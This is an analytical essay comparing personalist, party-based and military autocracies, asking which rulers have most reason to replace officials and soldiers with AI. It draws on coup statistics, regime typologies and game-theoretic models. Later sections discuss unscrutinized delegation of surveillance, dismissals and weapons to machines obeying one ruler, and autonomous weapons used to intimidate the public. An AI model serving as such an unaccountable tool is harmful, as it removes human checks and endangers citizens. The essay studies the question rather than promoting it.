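# Which autocracies have most reason to replace officials and soldiers with AI: personalist, party-based and military regimes compared

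## The three kinds of autocracy and the question about machines

An autocracy is a state whose rulers either did not win office in reasonably fair and competitive elections, or won it that way and then closed off the competition. An autocrat relies on officers to command his troops, officials to carry out his orders and party figures to line up support. These insiders are also the people best placed to throw him out. The political scientist Barbara Geddes observed in *Authoritarian Breakdown* (2004) that the greatest threat to a leader's hold on office usually comes from inside this ruling group rather than from the opposition.

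Artificial intelligence might let rulers depend less on officials and soldiers who could become rivals. A machine that obeys one person can stand guard or sift reports without gaining a following in the barracks or a seat on the central committee. This might appeal most to a leader who rules alone, less to the head of a ruling party, and differently again to a junta of generals, who would be replacing their own subordinates. A politburo or junta that can still restrain the leader might also slow him down when he hands decisions to machines that nobody else has checked. No study appears to test the whole comparison, so anyone who wants an answer has to assemble it from research on how autocracies work and from what governments have done.

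Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that nearly every type of government has some reason to want military AI. Democracies can use it to spare their soldiers and lighten the burden of war on the population. Autocracies do not trust their people, Horowitz wrote, so they find it "inherently attractive" to hand parts of military decision-making to algorithms and to rely less on humans to fight.

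Horowitz makes the claim in one sentence of a long article and does not test it. The sentence does not distinguish between kinds of autocracy or specify who "their people" are. If the phrase means the public from which an army draws its recruits, most autocrats probably share the motive to some degree. If it means generals and ministers, the motive should depend on what they can do to the ruler, which varies a great deal from one autocracy to the next.

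Economists spent decades comparing growth in democracies with growth in autocracies as a single group, which hid differences among the autocracies. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, separated autocracies with working institutions from those in which one person or a small elite holds power. From 1961 to 2010, across 176 countries, annual growth averaged 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.31 percent in the institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in the personalist ones.

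Horowitz's theory of how armed forces adopt new technology gives another reason to expect regimes to differ. Horowitz argues that adoption is harder when an innovation upsets an organization's idea of its main task or threatens the standing of its elite. Horowitz's example is the US Air Force, where fighter pilots dominate and investment in uninhabited aircraft has been hesitant. In a military regime, that kind of elite is also the government, so it would probably be selective about which soldiers machines may replace, though Horowitz does not draw this conclusion.

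### Who rules, and what holds them together

Most of this research starts from the classification in Geddes's *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999). Geddes argued that kinds of authoritarian rule differ from one another as much as they differ from democracy, and sorted them by who controls access to power. The classification gives little weight to formal institutions because so many of them are façades.

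In a **military regime**, a group of officers chooses the country's leader and has some influence on policy. In a **party-based regime** (which Geddes first called "single-party" and later "dominant-party"), one party dominates access to office and control over policy. The party has some power over the leader at least part of the time, and it controls officials' careers. In a **personalist regime**, access to office and its benefits depends on the discretion of one man. He may wear a uniform and may have founded a party, but neither the army nor the party makes decisions independently of him.

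Personalist regimes seldom start out that way. They usually grow out of a struggle among the people who seized power together, who often see the danger coming and try to prevent it. Before the 1976 coup in Argentina, the factions of the armed forces spent months negotiating how to share power, and the resulting arrangements were so cumbersome that they sometimes nearly paralyzed the government. Plotters also look for an uncharismatic, rule-abiding officer to install as leader. In Brazil they chose General Humberto Castello Branco, who behaved as they had hoped, but General Augusto Pinochet, chosen in Chile for much the same reasons, concentrated power in his own hands.

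Geddes then asked why some ruling groups hold together under strain while others split, and used simple game theory to answer. Professional officers, on her reading of the research, mostly care more about the survival and efficacy of the military than about anything else, holding office included. The outcome they dread is one part of the army fighting another. So their situation resembles the game known as Battle of the Sexes, in which one member of a couple prefers the movies and the other the opera, but each would sooner go anywhere together than go alone. Geddes gives illustrative payoffs for an officer corps in which the majority would rather stay out of politics and a minority would rather take over:

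| What happens | Majority's payoff | Minority's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay in the barracks | 5 | 4 |
| Both intervene | 4 | 5 |
| The minority tries a coup alone and fails | 3 | −20 |
| The majority seizes power against the minority's opposition | 0 | −10 |

Once the whole army is in power, or out of it, neither faction gains by acting alone. Officers therefore tend to go along with whoever moves first, so a small group of plotters can lead an army into a coup it never much wanted. Juntas are fragile for the same reason. When a quarrel inside the junta threatens to split the army, most officers would rather give up the government and return to the barracks, where they still have careers and salaries.

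Unlike military officers, party officials have no barracks to return to if they give up power. They want to hold office, whether for policy, influence or money. Geddes compares their position to a stag hunt, in which the hunters must surround the animal. If one wanders off, the stag can escape through the gap, and all the hunters, including the one who left, go without the meal.

| What happens | Leader's faction | Rival faction |
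|---|---|---|
| Both factions hold office | 10 | 8 |
| The party rules but shuts the rivals out | 9 | 3 |
| The party loses power and the rivals hold office in opposition | 1 | 5 |
| Neither holds office | 0 | 0 |

When the leader's faction shuts its rivals out, it loses a little and they lose a lot. On these numbers, the excluded faction gets 3, but it would get 5 in opposition to a new government. Established ruling parties therefore co-opt their critics more often than they expel them.

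Geddes applies the basic logic of the party game to the clique around a personalist ruler, with two changes. Exclusion is much worse, since it can mean poverty, exile, prison or assassination. The leader's own faction may also gain by excluding others, because the benefits of office are largely spoils, which fewer people would then share.

Geddes modeled factions, but the payoffs in her model also bear on replacing people with AI. Of the three ruling groups, only the personalist clique can gain by having fewer members. A party leader who replaces cadres with software makes enemies of people who would have stayed partners. A junta that replaces fellow officers risks the split it fears most. This is an inference from a stylized model. In the same model, people who owe everything to one man and have no political base of their own have strong reasons to stay with him whether he succeeds or fails,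 so a ruler surrounded by them may have less cause to replace them than his isolation suggests.

Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, also objected to the model itself. She accepted that parties prolong dictatorships but complained that Geddes's account does not make clear how the dictator keeps powerful rivals from emerging inside the ruling party, or why some party-based regimes are more vulnerable than others. She looked instead at the bargaining between dictator and party, and argued that regular multiparty elections can strengthen the party's position. If that is right, two governments of the same type can differ in how far insiders can restrain the leader, which is the factor that matters most here.

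### How a regime gets its label

The 1999 study covered 163 regimes in 94 countries, leaving out monarchies and regimes that lasted less than three years. Geddes, Wright and Frantz rebuilt the collection with stricter rules in *New Data Set*, a preprint of their 2014 article *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. Their version covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It contains 4,587 country-years (one country in one year).

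A regime here means the basic rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences the choice of leader and policy. A regime can therefore outlive its leader. Egypt's regime continued after assassins killed Anwar Sadat, because Hosni Mubarak came from the same inner circle and governed by the same rules. A regime can also give way directly to another autocracy. Iran has been an autocracy for its whole independent history, but the data contain two Iranian regimes, the Shah's monarchy until 1979 and clerical rule after it, because the revolution brought in an entirely different leadership group.

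Under the coding rules, an autocratic regime begins when someone takes executive power undemocratically, when an elected government restricts later competition (for example, by arresting the opposition), or when the military allows elections but bars a popular party or dictates important policies. It ends when the incumbents lose a competitive election and let the winner take office, when they are ousted by force and a government with different rules takes over, or when the ruling group changes the rules so that a different group can supply leaders or make policy.

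Geddes and colleagues identify three regimes in Bolivia between 1964 and 1979, although current or former military men governed throughout and the period can look like one long military dictatorship. General René Barrientos ruled with a populist faction of the army and civilian allies until his death in 1969. A junta of top commanders followed. In 1971 Colonel Hugo Banzer took power and established a regime under his personal control.

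A regime's type depends on who controls policy, the selection of leaders and the security apparatus: a party, the military as an institution, a royal family, or a narrower group around one man. Coders answer factual questions, such as who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed, and the combined answers determine the type.

Uganda under Idi Amin (1971–1979) counts as a personalist regime rather than a military one, even though Amin was a general who overthrew a civilian president, Milton Obote, in a coup. Amin shut most of the military out of decision-making, and other officers could not restrain him.

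Brazil was a military regime from 1964 to 1985. Senior officers chose each president in consultation with a small number of civilians, under rules set by the regime's own institutions, and the officer corps kept that power as presidents changed.

Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) was a party-based regime. General Manuel Ávila Camacho handed the presidency to his chosen successor, the civilian lawyer Miguel Alemán. Both belonged to the party, and the same regime continued under Alemán.

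Egypt before 2011 was a hybrid of personalist and party rule. Its dictators had taken over much of the decision-making, which is a personalist trait. But the ruling party was deeply rooted in the bureaucracy, operated across the country, offered ambitious people a way to advance and had some influence over decisions. Geddes and colleagues describe a continuum from party rule to personal rule, divided by a line, and place Egypt close to that line on the party side. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya falls on the personalist side.

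Published results for one kind of autocracy can include hybrids. In their charts, Geddes and colleagues count mixtures that include a ruling party as party-based and mixtures of military and personal rule as military. A failure rate for "military regimes" in that article therefore covers some governments in which one officer had already gained considerable power over the others. The charts also include two rarer forms, counting oligarchies, such as South Africa before 1994, as party-based and governments that hold competitive elections under an army's veto as military.

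Monarchies form a separate category. The Shah of Iran resembled a personalist ruler in making the basic decisions with a few advisers he chose himself, but in a monarchy a ruling family controls the succession and can outlast any one member. A comparison of personalist, party-based and military regimes therefore does not directly answer the question for absolute monarchies.

### What other typologies would do with the same cases

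José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland built the best-known rival classification, aiming for rules that anyone could apply without argument. They count a non-royal autocracy as military if its leader has ever been an officer, and as civilian otherwise.

| Case | Geddes and colleagues | Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda under Amin | Personalist | Military |
| Bolivia under the commanders' junta, 1969–1971 | Military | Military |
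| Mexico under General Ávila Camacho | Party-based | Military |
| Mexico under Alemán | Party-based | Civilian |
| Poland under General Jaruzelski, after 1981 | Party-based | Military |

Their classification rule yields more than twice as many country-years of military government. It is easy to replicate, and it suits some questions about which a leader's background is informative. It is nearly useless for judging which autocracies have most reason to replace officials and soldiers with AI, because it puts a strongman whom no officer can restrain in the same class as a general who answers to a junta.

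Scholars have also sorted autocracies by how rulers acquire and keep power, or by the presence of multiparty elections or other nominally democratic institutions, as Escribà-Folch and Timoneda recount in *Personalism in Dictatorships*. Another scheme divides them into four types by whether the leader faces constraints and whether he and his supporters are soldiers or civilians. This scheme has some value here because Geddes's personalist category mixes strongmen who rose through the army with strongmen who never served, and the two may feel differently about replacing troops.

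### From a label to a yearly score

Geddes saw from the start that fixed categories have a weakness, because many regimes change as they age. She explains in a footnote to her 1999 article that she classified the whole of such a regime by its later, usually more stable, period. The years in which colleagues could still restrain a future strongman are therefore counted as personalist. The 2014 data also give each regime a single type for its whole duration.

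Milan Svolik, a political scientist who studies power-sharing in dictatorships, made the sharpest criticism. He argued that the categories are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. "Military", "single-party" and "personalist" each measure a different aspect of a government, so nobody can say objectively when a military or single-party regime has become personalist. A party may run the country's administration while one man runs the party, and a researcher who must choose one label has to ignore one of these facts.

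Many researchers now treat personalism as a quantity that every autocracy has more or less of, and that can rise or fall from year to year. Early attempts relied on proxies such as a leader's years in office, which are partly a result of the power they were supposed to measure. The current score draws on eight observable facts about each ruler in each year. Four concern the party and civil offices:

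- whether access to office depends on personal loyalty to the leader;
- whether he created a new support party after taking power;
- whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
- whether that committee is missing or merely approves his decisions.

The other four concern the security forces:

- whether he personally controls the security apparatus;
- whether he promotes loyal officers, or officers from his own group, and forces others to retire;
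- whether he has created a paramilitary force, a presidential guard or another new force loyal to himself;
- whether he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

To turn the answers into one number, Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021), used an item response model, a tool that examiners use to infer ability from right and wrong answers. Personal power plays the part of ability. In the standard two-parameter form, the probability that ruler *j* gets a "yes" on item *i* is

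P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

where θⱼ is the ruler's personal power in that year, bᵢ is the level of power at which a "yes" becomes as likely as a "no", and aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong rulers from weak ones. Two rulers with four yeses each can therefore receive different scores, depending on which four. The published score runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for more personal rule. Wright also estimated party dominance and military rule as separate dimensions that vary over time, so that a government can be high on two of them at once.

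Yearly data show changes in personalism that a single regime label hides. According to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, personalism rises quickly on average in a leader's first years and levels off after about twenty, though few leaders last that long. The average stay in office is 8.81 years. New dictators also focus more on the army than on the party or civil offices. The four military items, taken alone, may be more useful for questions about soldiers, and the party items for questions about officials.

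One item in the score is the creation of a new force loyal to the ruler. This causes a problem when the score is used to predict replacement by machines. If a president sets up a guard of armed robots under his own command, a coder could reasonably answer "yes" to that item, and the score would rise because of the change it was meant to predict. It is safer to use scores from the years before the machines arrived.

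Blattman and colleagues still use a yes-or-no category, though they concede that it throws away information and that personalization is often gradual. They argue that it is natural to think of regimes as coming in types and that the results are easier to interpret. To address the problem of arbitrary cut-offs, they repeat the analysis with eight codings of autocracy and six measures of personalism. An analyst looking at a single government can be less formal, giving it a label, working through the eight items, and distrusting any conclusion that depends on the label alone.

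Personalism has been growing by either method. The average score rose more or less steadily between 1950 and 2010. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, found that personalist dictatorships made up 23 percent of all autocracies in 1988 and 40 percent in 2010. Both series end in 2010, and the evidence for later years is mostly expert judgement, which points to further growth. CNAS thought the rise had continued. Democracy Paradox's *Personalist Strongmen* (2023) described personalist rule as the predominant form of authoritarianism, and China as a collegial system becoming more personal. The Oslo political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen, in Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, also thought personalist rule was growing. If personalist rulers do turn out to have the strongest motive to replace people with AI, a growing share of the world's autocracies has that motive.

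### Advice, delegation and replacement

Horowitz's sentence about autocracies combines two changes that a ruler would want to keep apart: outsourcing part of a decision to an algorithm, which need not remove anyone from the payroll, and relying less on humans to fight, which does. The article gives examples of each, all as of 2018 and two from democracies.

Some systems only give **advice**. Project Maven, a US military program, set out to automate the analysis of drone video. The software identifies and tags what is in the video, and people decide what to do about it. A general who receives better intelligence this way still commands as many troops and is just as able to turn them on the president.

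With **delegation**, which goes further, the machine takes over a task or decision that used to belong to an official or soldier. South Korea developed the SGR-A1, a semi-autonomous weapon system that does part of a sentry's job, to protect the demilitarized zone against attack from the North. But "semi-autonomous" implies that people still do some of the work, and a ruler who fears his soldiers still needs those people.

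**Replacement** means that machines take over people's jobs and the unit shrinks or disappears. Horowitz cites reports that the Russian military was designing autonomous vehicles to guard its ballistic missile bases. If such vehicles took the place of the guards, there would be fewer armed men at the base to obey a rebellious commander. It would only be delegation if the vehicles patrolled alongside the same number of guards.

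Delegation is **unscrutinized** when no person or body independent of the ruler has examined it or can reverse it. This can be true of a small clerical task as well as a weapon. Suppose a president's private office acquires a program that reads officers' messages, rates their loyalty and issues dismissal orders on its own. The general staff is not allowed to inspect the program, the party's executive committee learns of each dismissal afterwards, and no court can reinstate an officer. In a country with a working junta or politburo, some member would have a motive to object and some power to do so.

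## How much rulers of each kind fear their own elites

The head of a junta is more likely than any other kind of autocrat to lose his post in a given year, but a personalist ruler is more likely to end up dead, in prison or in exile when he falls. Which ruler fears his elites most therefore depends on whether we judge by the risk of losing power, the consequences of losing it, or the precautions rulers take. A ruler who would live comfortably after his removal has less reason to pay for guards that cannot conspire.

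### How often insiders remove rulers

Coups by soldiers or other insiders brought down about a third of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, according to course material from Saylor Academy, an online education provider. Nonviolent mass protest brought down 7 percent.

Milan Svolik's often-quoted finding that insiders remove most dictators covers only rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means, so the two results need not conflict. Suppose 100 autocrats leave office, 33 of them in coups and 50 through death, retirement or a scheduled handover. Coups then make up 33 percent of all exits and 66 percent of the 50 unconstitutional ones.

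In their 2018 book *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz counted how often regimes ended, rather than how often individual leaders' rule ended. About a third of those regimes ended in coups and about a quarter in elections, according to *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of the book. Coups had also brought 45 percent of the regimes to power, so many autocrats know from experience how to organize one.

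Geddes and colleagues found that autocratic regimes survive their leader's fall about half the time, so the end of a regime is a poor proxy for the fall of a leader. In their data, the average leader lasts about seven years before being ousted, half as long as the average regime.

Leaders of military regimes lose power most often, at a rate of 16 to 20 percent a year depending on the dataset, compared with about 5 percent for monarchs. Party leaders lose power slightly more often than monarchs. Personalist rulers lose power less often than military leaders, but when they do, the regime usually ends too. These rates exclude natural deaths, foreign invasions, and anyone who took power and lost it between one January 1 and the next. This last exclusion probably understates the rate for juntas most, since they change leaders fastest.

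Some of the turnover in juntas is orderly. Officers who can enforce a term limit do not need a coup to remove a president, and a general who expects to hand over power on schedule has less to fear than the raw turnover rate suggests. But *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright 2014), a review of research on governments led by soldiers, reports that other officers carry out most of the removals.

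According to the review, the head of a new junta is vulnerable because any officer with a few hundred troops could oust him. To discourage this, he promises officers a share of the spoils and some influence over policy. To make the promise believable, he may retire from active duty, which limits his control over other officers' careers, or let colleagues run the security services. Senior officers in a disciplined army can promise that their subordinates won't rebel, but they can't do so if ethnic or personal rivalries divide the army, so the leader has to worry about the junior ranks as well.

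Most coup statistics combine these dangers. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, built global data that distinguish coups "from above", in which leading officers move against civilian elites, the ruler and the security men loyal to him. A ruler who fears his chief of staff would want to replace different people from one who fears a captain with a tank company.

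Coup counts also miss insiders who bring a ruler down by refusing to act. Slobodan Milošević lost power in 2000 partly because Serbian soldiers were unwilling to shoot protesters. The Egyptian army arguably removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011 because the alternative was to fire on the crowds. A dataset may well list such cases as popular uprisings, although the ruler fell because his own forces would not defend him.

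The long-run averages probably overstate the risk of a coup today. Coups have become much rarer since the 1980s, partly because there are fewer military regimes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, put these at 38 percent of all autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and at under 10 percent when they wrote, after the Arab Spring. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, written after Viktor Yanukovych's fall in Ukraine, said revolts had overtaken coups as the most common way autocrats left office. If that has continued, many rulers may now worry more about soldiers refusing to put down a revolt than about plots against them.

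### What removal costs the ruler

Geddes and colleagues also found that 69 percent of personalist rulers faced exile, prison or death immediately after losing office, compared with 37 percent of party leaders. Monarchs and military leaders fell in between.

A ruler usually fares worse if the regime collapses along with him, because his enemies, rather than his former allies, then decide what to do with him. Military leaders are the exception. They are no more likely to fare badly when the regime collapses than when it survives. A ruler's fate also depends on what replaces the regime. The table gives the percentage of leaders who escaped exile, prison and death after their regimes collapsed.

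| Regime that collapsed | Another autocracy followed | Democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Party-based | 36% | 80% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

Personalist rulers replaced by a democracy fare no better than party leaders replaced by another dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues suggest that this is because an army or a well-developed party can outlast the regime it served and hold the new government to a promise of immunity, while a personalist ruler's circle of cronies can't. The explanation is plausible, but these percentages don't account for poverty or civil war, which might contribute to both personalist rule and violent endings.

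Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans found that military dictators, rather than personalists, fare worst. Geddes and colleagues trace the disagreement to the definition of "military". Debs and Goemans used Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland's classification, which counts strongmen such as Idi Amin as military rulers. In Geddes's scheme, ex-officers account for 54 percent of the country-years of personalist rule. Together, the results suggest that a strongman from the military has more to fear than a general who answers to a junta. They provide less evidence about personalists who never served.

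These figures are also an imperfect measure of how much rulers fear insiders. Force brought down more than 90 percent of the personalist regimes that collapsed, compared with 64 percent of party-based regimes and 43 percent of military ones, but "force" here includes foreign invasions, insurgencies and uprisings as well as coups. Some of the personalists in the 69 percent were therefore victims of rebels or foreign armies, and the figure might be lower for those overthrown by their own officers. The difference may matter little to a ruler, since he faces the same fate if his guards desert him during a revolt.

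### Multiplying the chance by the cost

One simple way to combine the two measures is to multiply them, as the next table does with invented numbers. The chance is the probability that insiders will remove the ruler within a year. The loss is how much the ruler would lose if removed, from 0 to 10, where 10 means the ruler expects to die.

| Ruler | Yearly chance of removal | Loss if he falls | Expected loss per year |
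|---|---|---|---|
| Junta leader | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Personalist | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Party leader | 0.03 | 4 | 0.12 |

The junta leader is 2.4 times as likely to fall as the personalist, but the personalist would lose five times as much, so the personalist comes first. In general, with *p* for the chance and *L* for the loss, ruler A has more to fear than ruler B when

L_A / L_B > p_B / p_A

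Fairly ordinary events would reverse the order. If a foreign government offered the personalist a safe and comfortable exile, his loss might drop from 10 to 4 and his expected loss to 0.20, below the junta leader's. He would rank below the junta leader at any loss under 4.8, or with the loss still at 10 if he cut his yearly chance of removal below 0.024. The junta leader could also move into first place if he came to expect a trial for killings under his command, since a loss of 5 would raise his expected loss to 0.60.

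A party leader in a succession fight might face a 0.08 chance of being ousted. His expected loss would then be 0.32, more than the junta leader's. It would exceed the personalist's only if his chance of being ousted were above 0.125, or if he had reason to think his comrades would treat him far more harshly than a loss of 4 implies.

Multiplication also assumes that a loss of 10 is exactly five times as bad as a loss of 2, but many people dread catastrophe more than that. If the ruler's dread grows with the square of the loss, the personalist's lead widens to about tenfold, with a score of 5.0, while the junta leader and the party leader now tie at 0.48.

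Real figures give a less clear answer. Suppose the relevant risk is the yearly chance of losing power and then facing exile, prison or death. At the rates from Geddes and colleagues, a party leader's risk is slightly more than 5 percent times 37 percent, or about 2 percent a year. A military leader's is 16 to 20 percent times a share between 37 and 69 percent, or 6 to 14 percent a year. A personalist would need about a 9 percent yearly chance of losing power to reach the bottom of that range, and 20 percent to reach the top.

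So party leaders have least to fear on both the real and the invented figures. Whether personalist or military rulers have most to fear depends on how much worse the personalists' punishments are, since the figures treat exile and execution alike, and on how many of the removals insiders carried out. An analyst who assumes that personalists always have most to fear is relying on how much they lose when removed, and should check whether the ruler in question has somewhere to go, who would succeed him, and what happened to his predecessors.

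### What rulers do about the danger

Fear should also show in a ruler's precautions, such as counterbalancing, which means setting up rival armed forces to check the regular army. Escribà-Folch, Böhmelt and Pilster (2020), in *Authoritarian regimes and civil–military relations*, found that counterbalancing in autocracies since the 1960s was more strongly associated with personalist rulers than with other types.

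Their explanation is that a personalist regime has weak institutions and a narrow base of support. The ruler's followers share no unifying ideology, and their links to him are informal. A party leader can offer a rival a post that the party will still honor in five years, but a personalist can offer little except his word. He therefore has strong incentives to protect himself against coups by other means, and an armed counterweight looks particularly attractive.

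The statistical analysis supports the direction of that argument, but it can't be used to estimate how much more a given personalist ruler will counterbalance. It is also weaker evidence about fear than about behavior. A junta leader may be just as frightened of his colleagues, but they would be unlikely to let him raise a private army against them. Geddes and colleagues note that officers resent party militias and presidential bodyguards, and in a junta they can act on that resentment. Some of the difference between regimes may therefore reflect how much counterbalancing rulers are able to do.

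Some of the association may come from the definition, because a ruler who has built up his own guard is more likely to count as personalist. The yearly personalism score has the same problem.

A dictator's choice between counterbalancing the army and sharing power with it depends partly on how professional the army is. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* argues that a dictator who depends on other armed men does best to share power with the commanders of a professional army and consult them, because they can promise support and deliver it. In a less professional army, commanders can't guarantee other officers' support, so the dictator often tries to build a mass party or a paramilitary force as a counterweight. The data fit the argument about parties, since dictators from less professional armies were more likely to organize one.

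Parties seem to help regimes last. According to Geddes and colleagues, regimes whose military founders later created a party lasted three times as long on average as those whose military rulers had no civilian party. Part of that gap may exist because rulers who survive longer have more time to found a party. Still, a ruler who fears insiders won't necessarily want to do without them, and may recruit more people instead.

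Other rulers recruit foreigners into their armed forces. *The dictator's legionnaires*, by Mehrl and Escribà-Folch, studies this practice. Foreign recruits lack strong ties to the local society, so they are loyal to whoever recruited and pays them. They are probably the closest human equivalent to a machine that obeys one person, and a ruler who relies on them has shown that he will forgo soldiers with local ties to get obedience. But foreigners can still quit, bargain over pay or take orders from a rival who pays them.

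### Why few coups need not mean little fear

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new ruler faces a 15 percent chance of a coup each year. He jails the ablest generals, splits the army and sets up a presidential guard, and the chance falls to 5 percent. An observer who judged the threat ten years later by the very few coup attempts would underestimate it, because the ruler took those measures in response to the 15 percent risk and might face it again if he reversed them.

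The personalist's 0.05 in the earlier table may measure the danger left after his precautions. If so, with a loss of 10, the danger that led him to take them was 1.5 a year, three times the 0.50 in the table. The 1.5 helps explain his past purges and existing guard units, while the 0.50 is the risk left for any new measure to remove.

A test that looked only at coups and revolutions that happened would miss the leaders who acted in time to prevent them. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) therefore first estimates each leader's risk of coup and of revolution, using information such as his health, because a sick leader may face disloyal insiders well before any coup attempt. It then uses these estimates to test the theory that leaders liberalize when the public is the greater threat and concentrate power when the elite is. An analyst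 can use the same approach without the statistics by asking what would make a coup likely in a country this year before looking up how many it has had.

As a ruler gains power, elites also change how they attack. *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics*, a research summary on the textbook site Poliscidata, describes three stages. When personalism is low, elites can topple the leader in an "insider coup". At middle levels, insider coups become harder, and elites turn to more complex coups that change the whole regime. When personalism is at its highest, even a well-coordinated coup is too risky, and rivals turn to assassination.

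At the last stage, a ruler has most reason to worry about the people closest to him, who could assassinate him without commanding any troops. A count of coups would not capture this threat and would show the danger fading. This is one reason for the calculation to give a highly personalist ruler a large loss and a small chance of suffering it. It also suggests that he may fear his bodyguards and household staff more than his divisional commanders.

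A ruler may face few coups because his party settles disputes well and nobody wants one, or because he has jailed his generals. The coup record alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but the ruler's precautions help. He is probably fairly relaxed if he has a single army under its normal commanders and no private guard, but probably not if he keeps three rival forces and habitually jails officers.

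Even so, rival forces may be left over from a predecessor, so a recent change is a better clue to a ruler's fear than a long-standing arrangement. Kyzym's *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, published in November 2025, examines what autocrats do after a coup against them fails. Removal rates omit these episodes, although about half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed. Kyzym used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in countries that had a failed coup with the change over the same period in countries that did not. Counterbalancing rose moderately after failed coups.

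Kyzym attributes the increase more to opportunity than to fear. Setting up rival forces can provoke the army to retaliate, and the period after a failed coup is a better time to try it. A ruler may have wanted the new force for years. In a country where the army could still punish an attempt to create a private guard, the lack of one is therefore weak evidence that the ruler feels safe.

Grundholm notes in *Taking It Personal?* that the effect of personalization on the stability of autocracies remains uncertain, although earlier research has treated it as a survival strategy. If concentrating power does make a ruler safer, an established personalist may face less remaining danger than his likely fate after losing power would suggest. If it mainly replaces frequent, survivable coups with rare, deadly attacks, he may stay afraid even if few attempts are recorded.

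## What a ruler gains and loses by replacing people with machines

Capable subordinates serve a ruler better, but they are also more able to betray him. Political scientists call this the **loyalty-competence trade-off**. A ruler who fears his generals can appoint less capable ones, but he then has to rely on them in war.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published what the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In it, a ruler relies on a "vizier" for protection against an enemy. According to McMahon and Slantchev's summary in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), a competent vizier is more likely to notice when the enemy is weak, which gives him more reason to betray the ruler by doing nothing. A less competent vizier is more loyal and accepts lower pay. The ruler still avoids complete fools, who would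 waste resources because they can't tell a weak enemy from a strong one.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) gives another reason for the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In its model, subordinates choose how loyal to be, and their choice determines the ruler's chance of survival. Competent subordinates do less to keep the ruler in office because they have better prospects of finding work under the next one. Dictators who care most about economic performance therefore hire more competent people and have shorter tenures, while those who care more about the future hire incompetent people more often.

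Replacing officials with software may only partly solve Zakharov's problem. Software has no career to pursue under the next ruler, but it also lacks an incompetent crony's reason to defend his patron, which is that nobody else would employ him. A program is just as useful to whoever controls it next, so a rival who seizes the passwords gains control of all the software that replaced the ruler's staff.

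### When a strong army is dangerous

The **guardianship dilemma** is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. McMahon and Slantchev modeled this dilemma and concluded that the usual version of it is wrong, because a general who seizes power still faces the threat the army was meant to fight.

In the model, a general's strength *s* is his competence multiplied by the resources the ruler gives him. The ruler's own defences have strength 1, and the outside threat, which can be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion, has strength *T*. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), and the general then defeats the threat with probability s/(s + T). Personal rule is worth 1 to him and his present position is worth *b*. Attempting a coup costs him *e*. He compares these payoffs:

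- staying loyal: b × s/(s + T)
- attempting a coup: s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − e

Rearranging, he stays loyal when

T ≥ (s/e) × [s/(s + 1) − b − e]

For a general with s = 4, b = 0.4 and e = 0.2, the threshold is 20 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 4. If the threat is 1, loyalty is worth 0.32 to him and a coup 0.44, so he rebels. If the threat is 6, loyalty is worth 0.16 and a coup 0.12, so he stays loyal. The larger threat lowers the value of both choices, but it lowers the coup's value more.

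In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler can always prevent a coup when he and his general both know the size of the threat. He picks the ablest general from a group that does well under the regime, and if necessary gives him too few resources to rebel. This contradicts Egorov and Sonin's model, in which the ruler deliberately hires someone less able. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler pays for resources but not for competence, so he does better with an able general and a smaller army. However, that army may be too weak to meet the threat.

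Coups return when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably small gives the army just enough resources to meet a small one. The army stays loyal, but it is unprepared if the threat turns out to be large. If the ruler thinks the threat is probably large, the army gets more, though often still too little to meet a large threat. The general then uses those resources for a coup if the threat turns out to be small.

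This suggests that AI could help a ruler without replacing anyone. If software helped him judge threats from satellite images or intercepted messages without relying on the general staff, he would know better how large an army he needed. McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat gets closer to the army's. A ruler might therefore get some of the safety he wants from AI advice alone, provided that the officers he distrusts don't also control the data.

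The model also treats all military resources as equally useful in a coup, which McMahon and Slantchev admit is a simplification. Submarines and fighter jets may add little to a plot, so replacing their crews with machines might protect the ruler much less than replacing the crews of tanks stationed near the palace.

### The argument that AI removes both problems

The political scientist Heather Roff made an early version of this argument in a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. Roff starts from the theory that a leader survives by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people he needs to stay in power. If he could buy autonomous weapons and link them to systems that track people's movements and recognize their faces, he would not need to give the weapons money or status, and they would keep working whatever his policies were. He could use them to intimidate the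 public and also members of the coalition, whose support he would otherwise have to reward.

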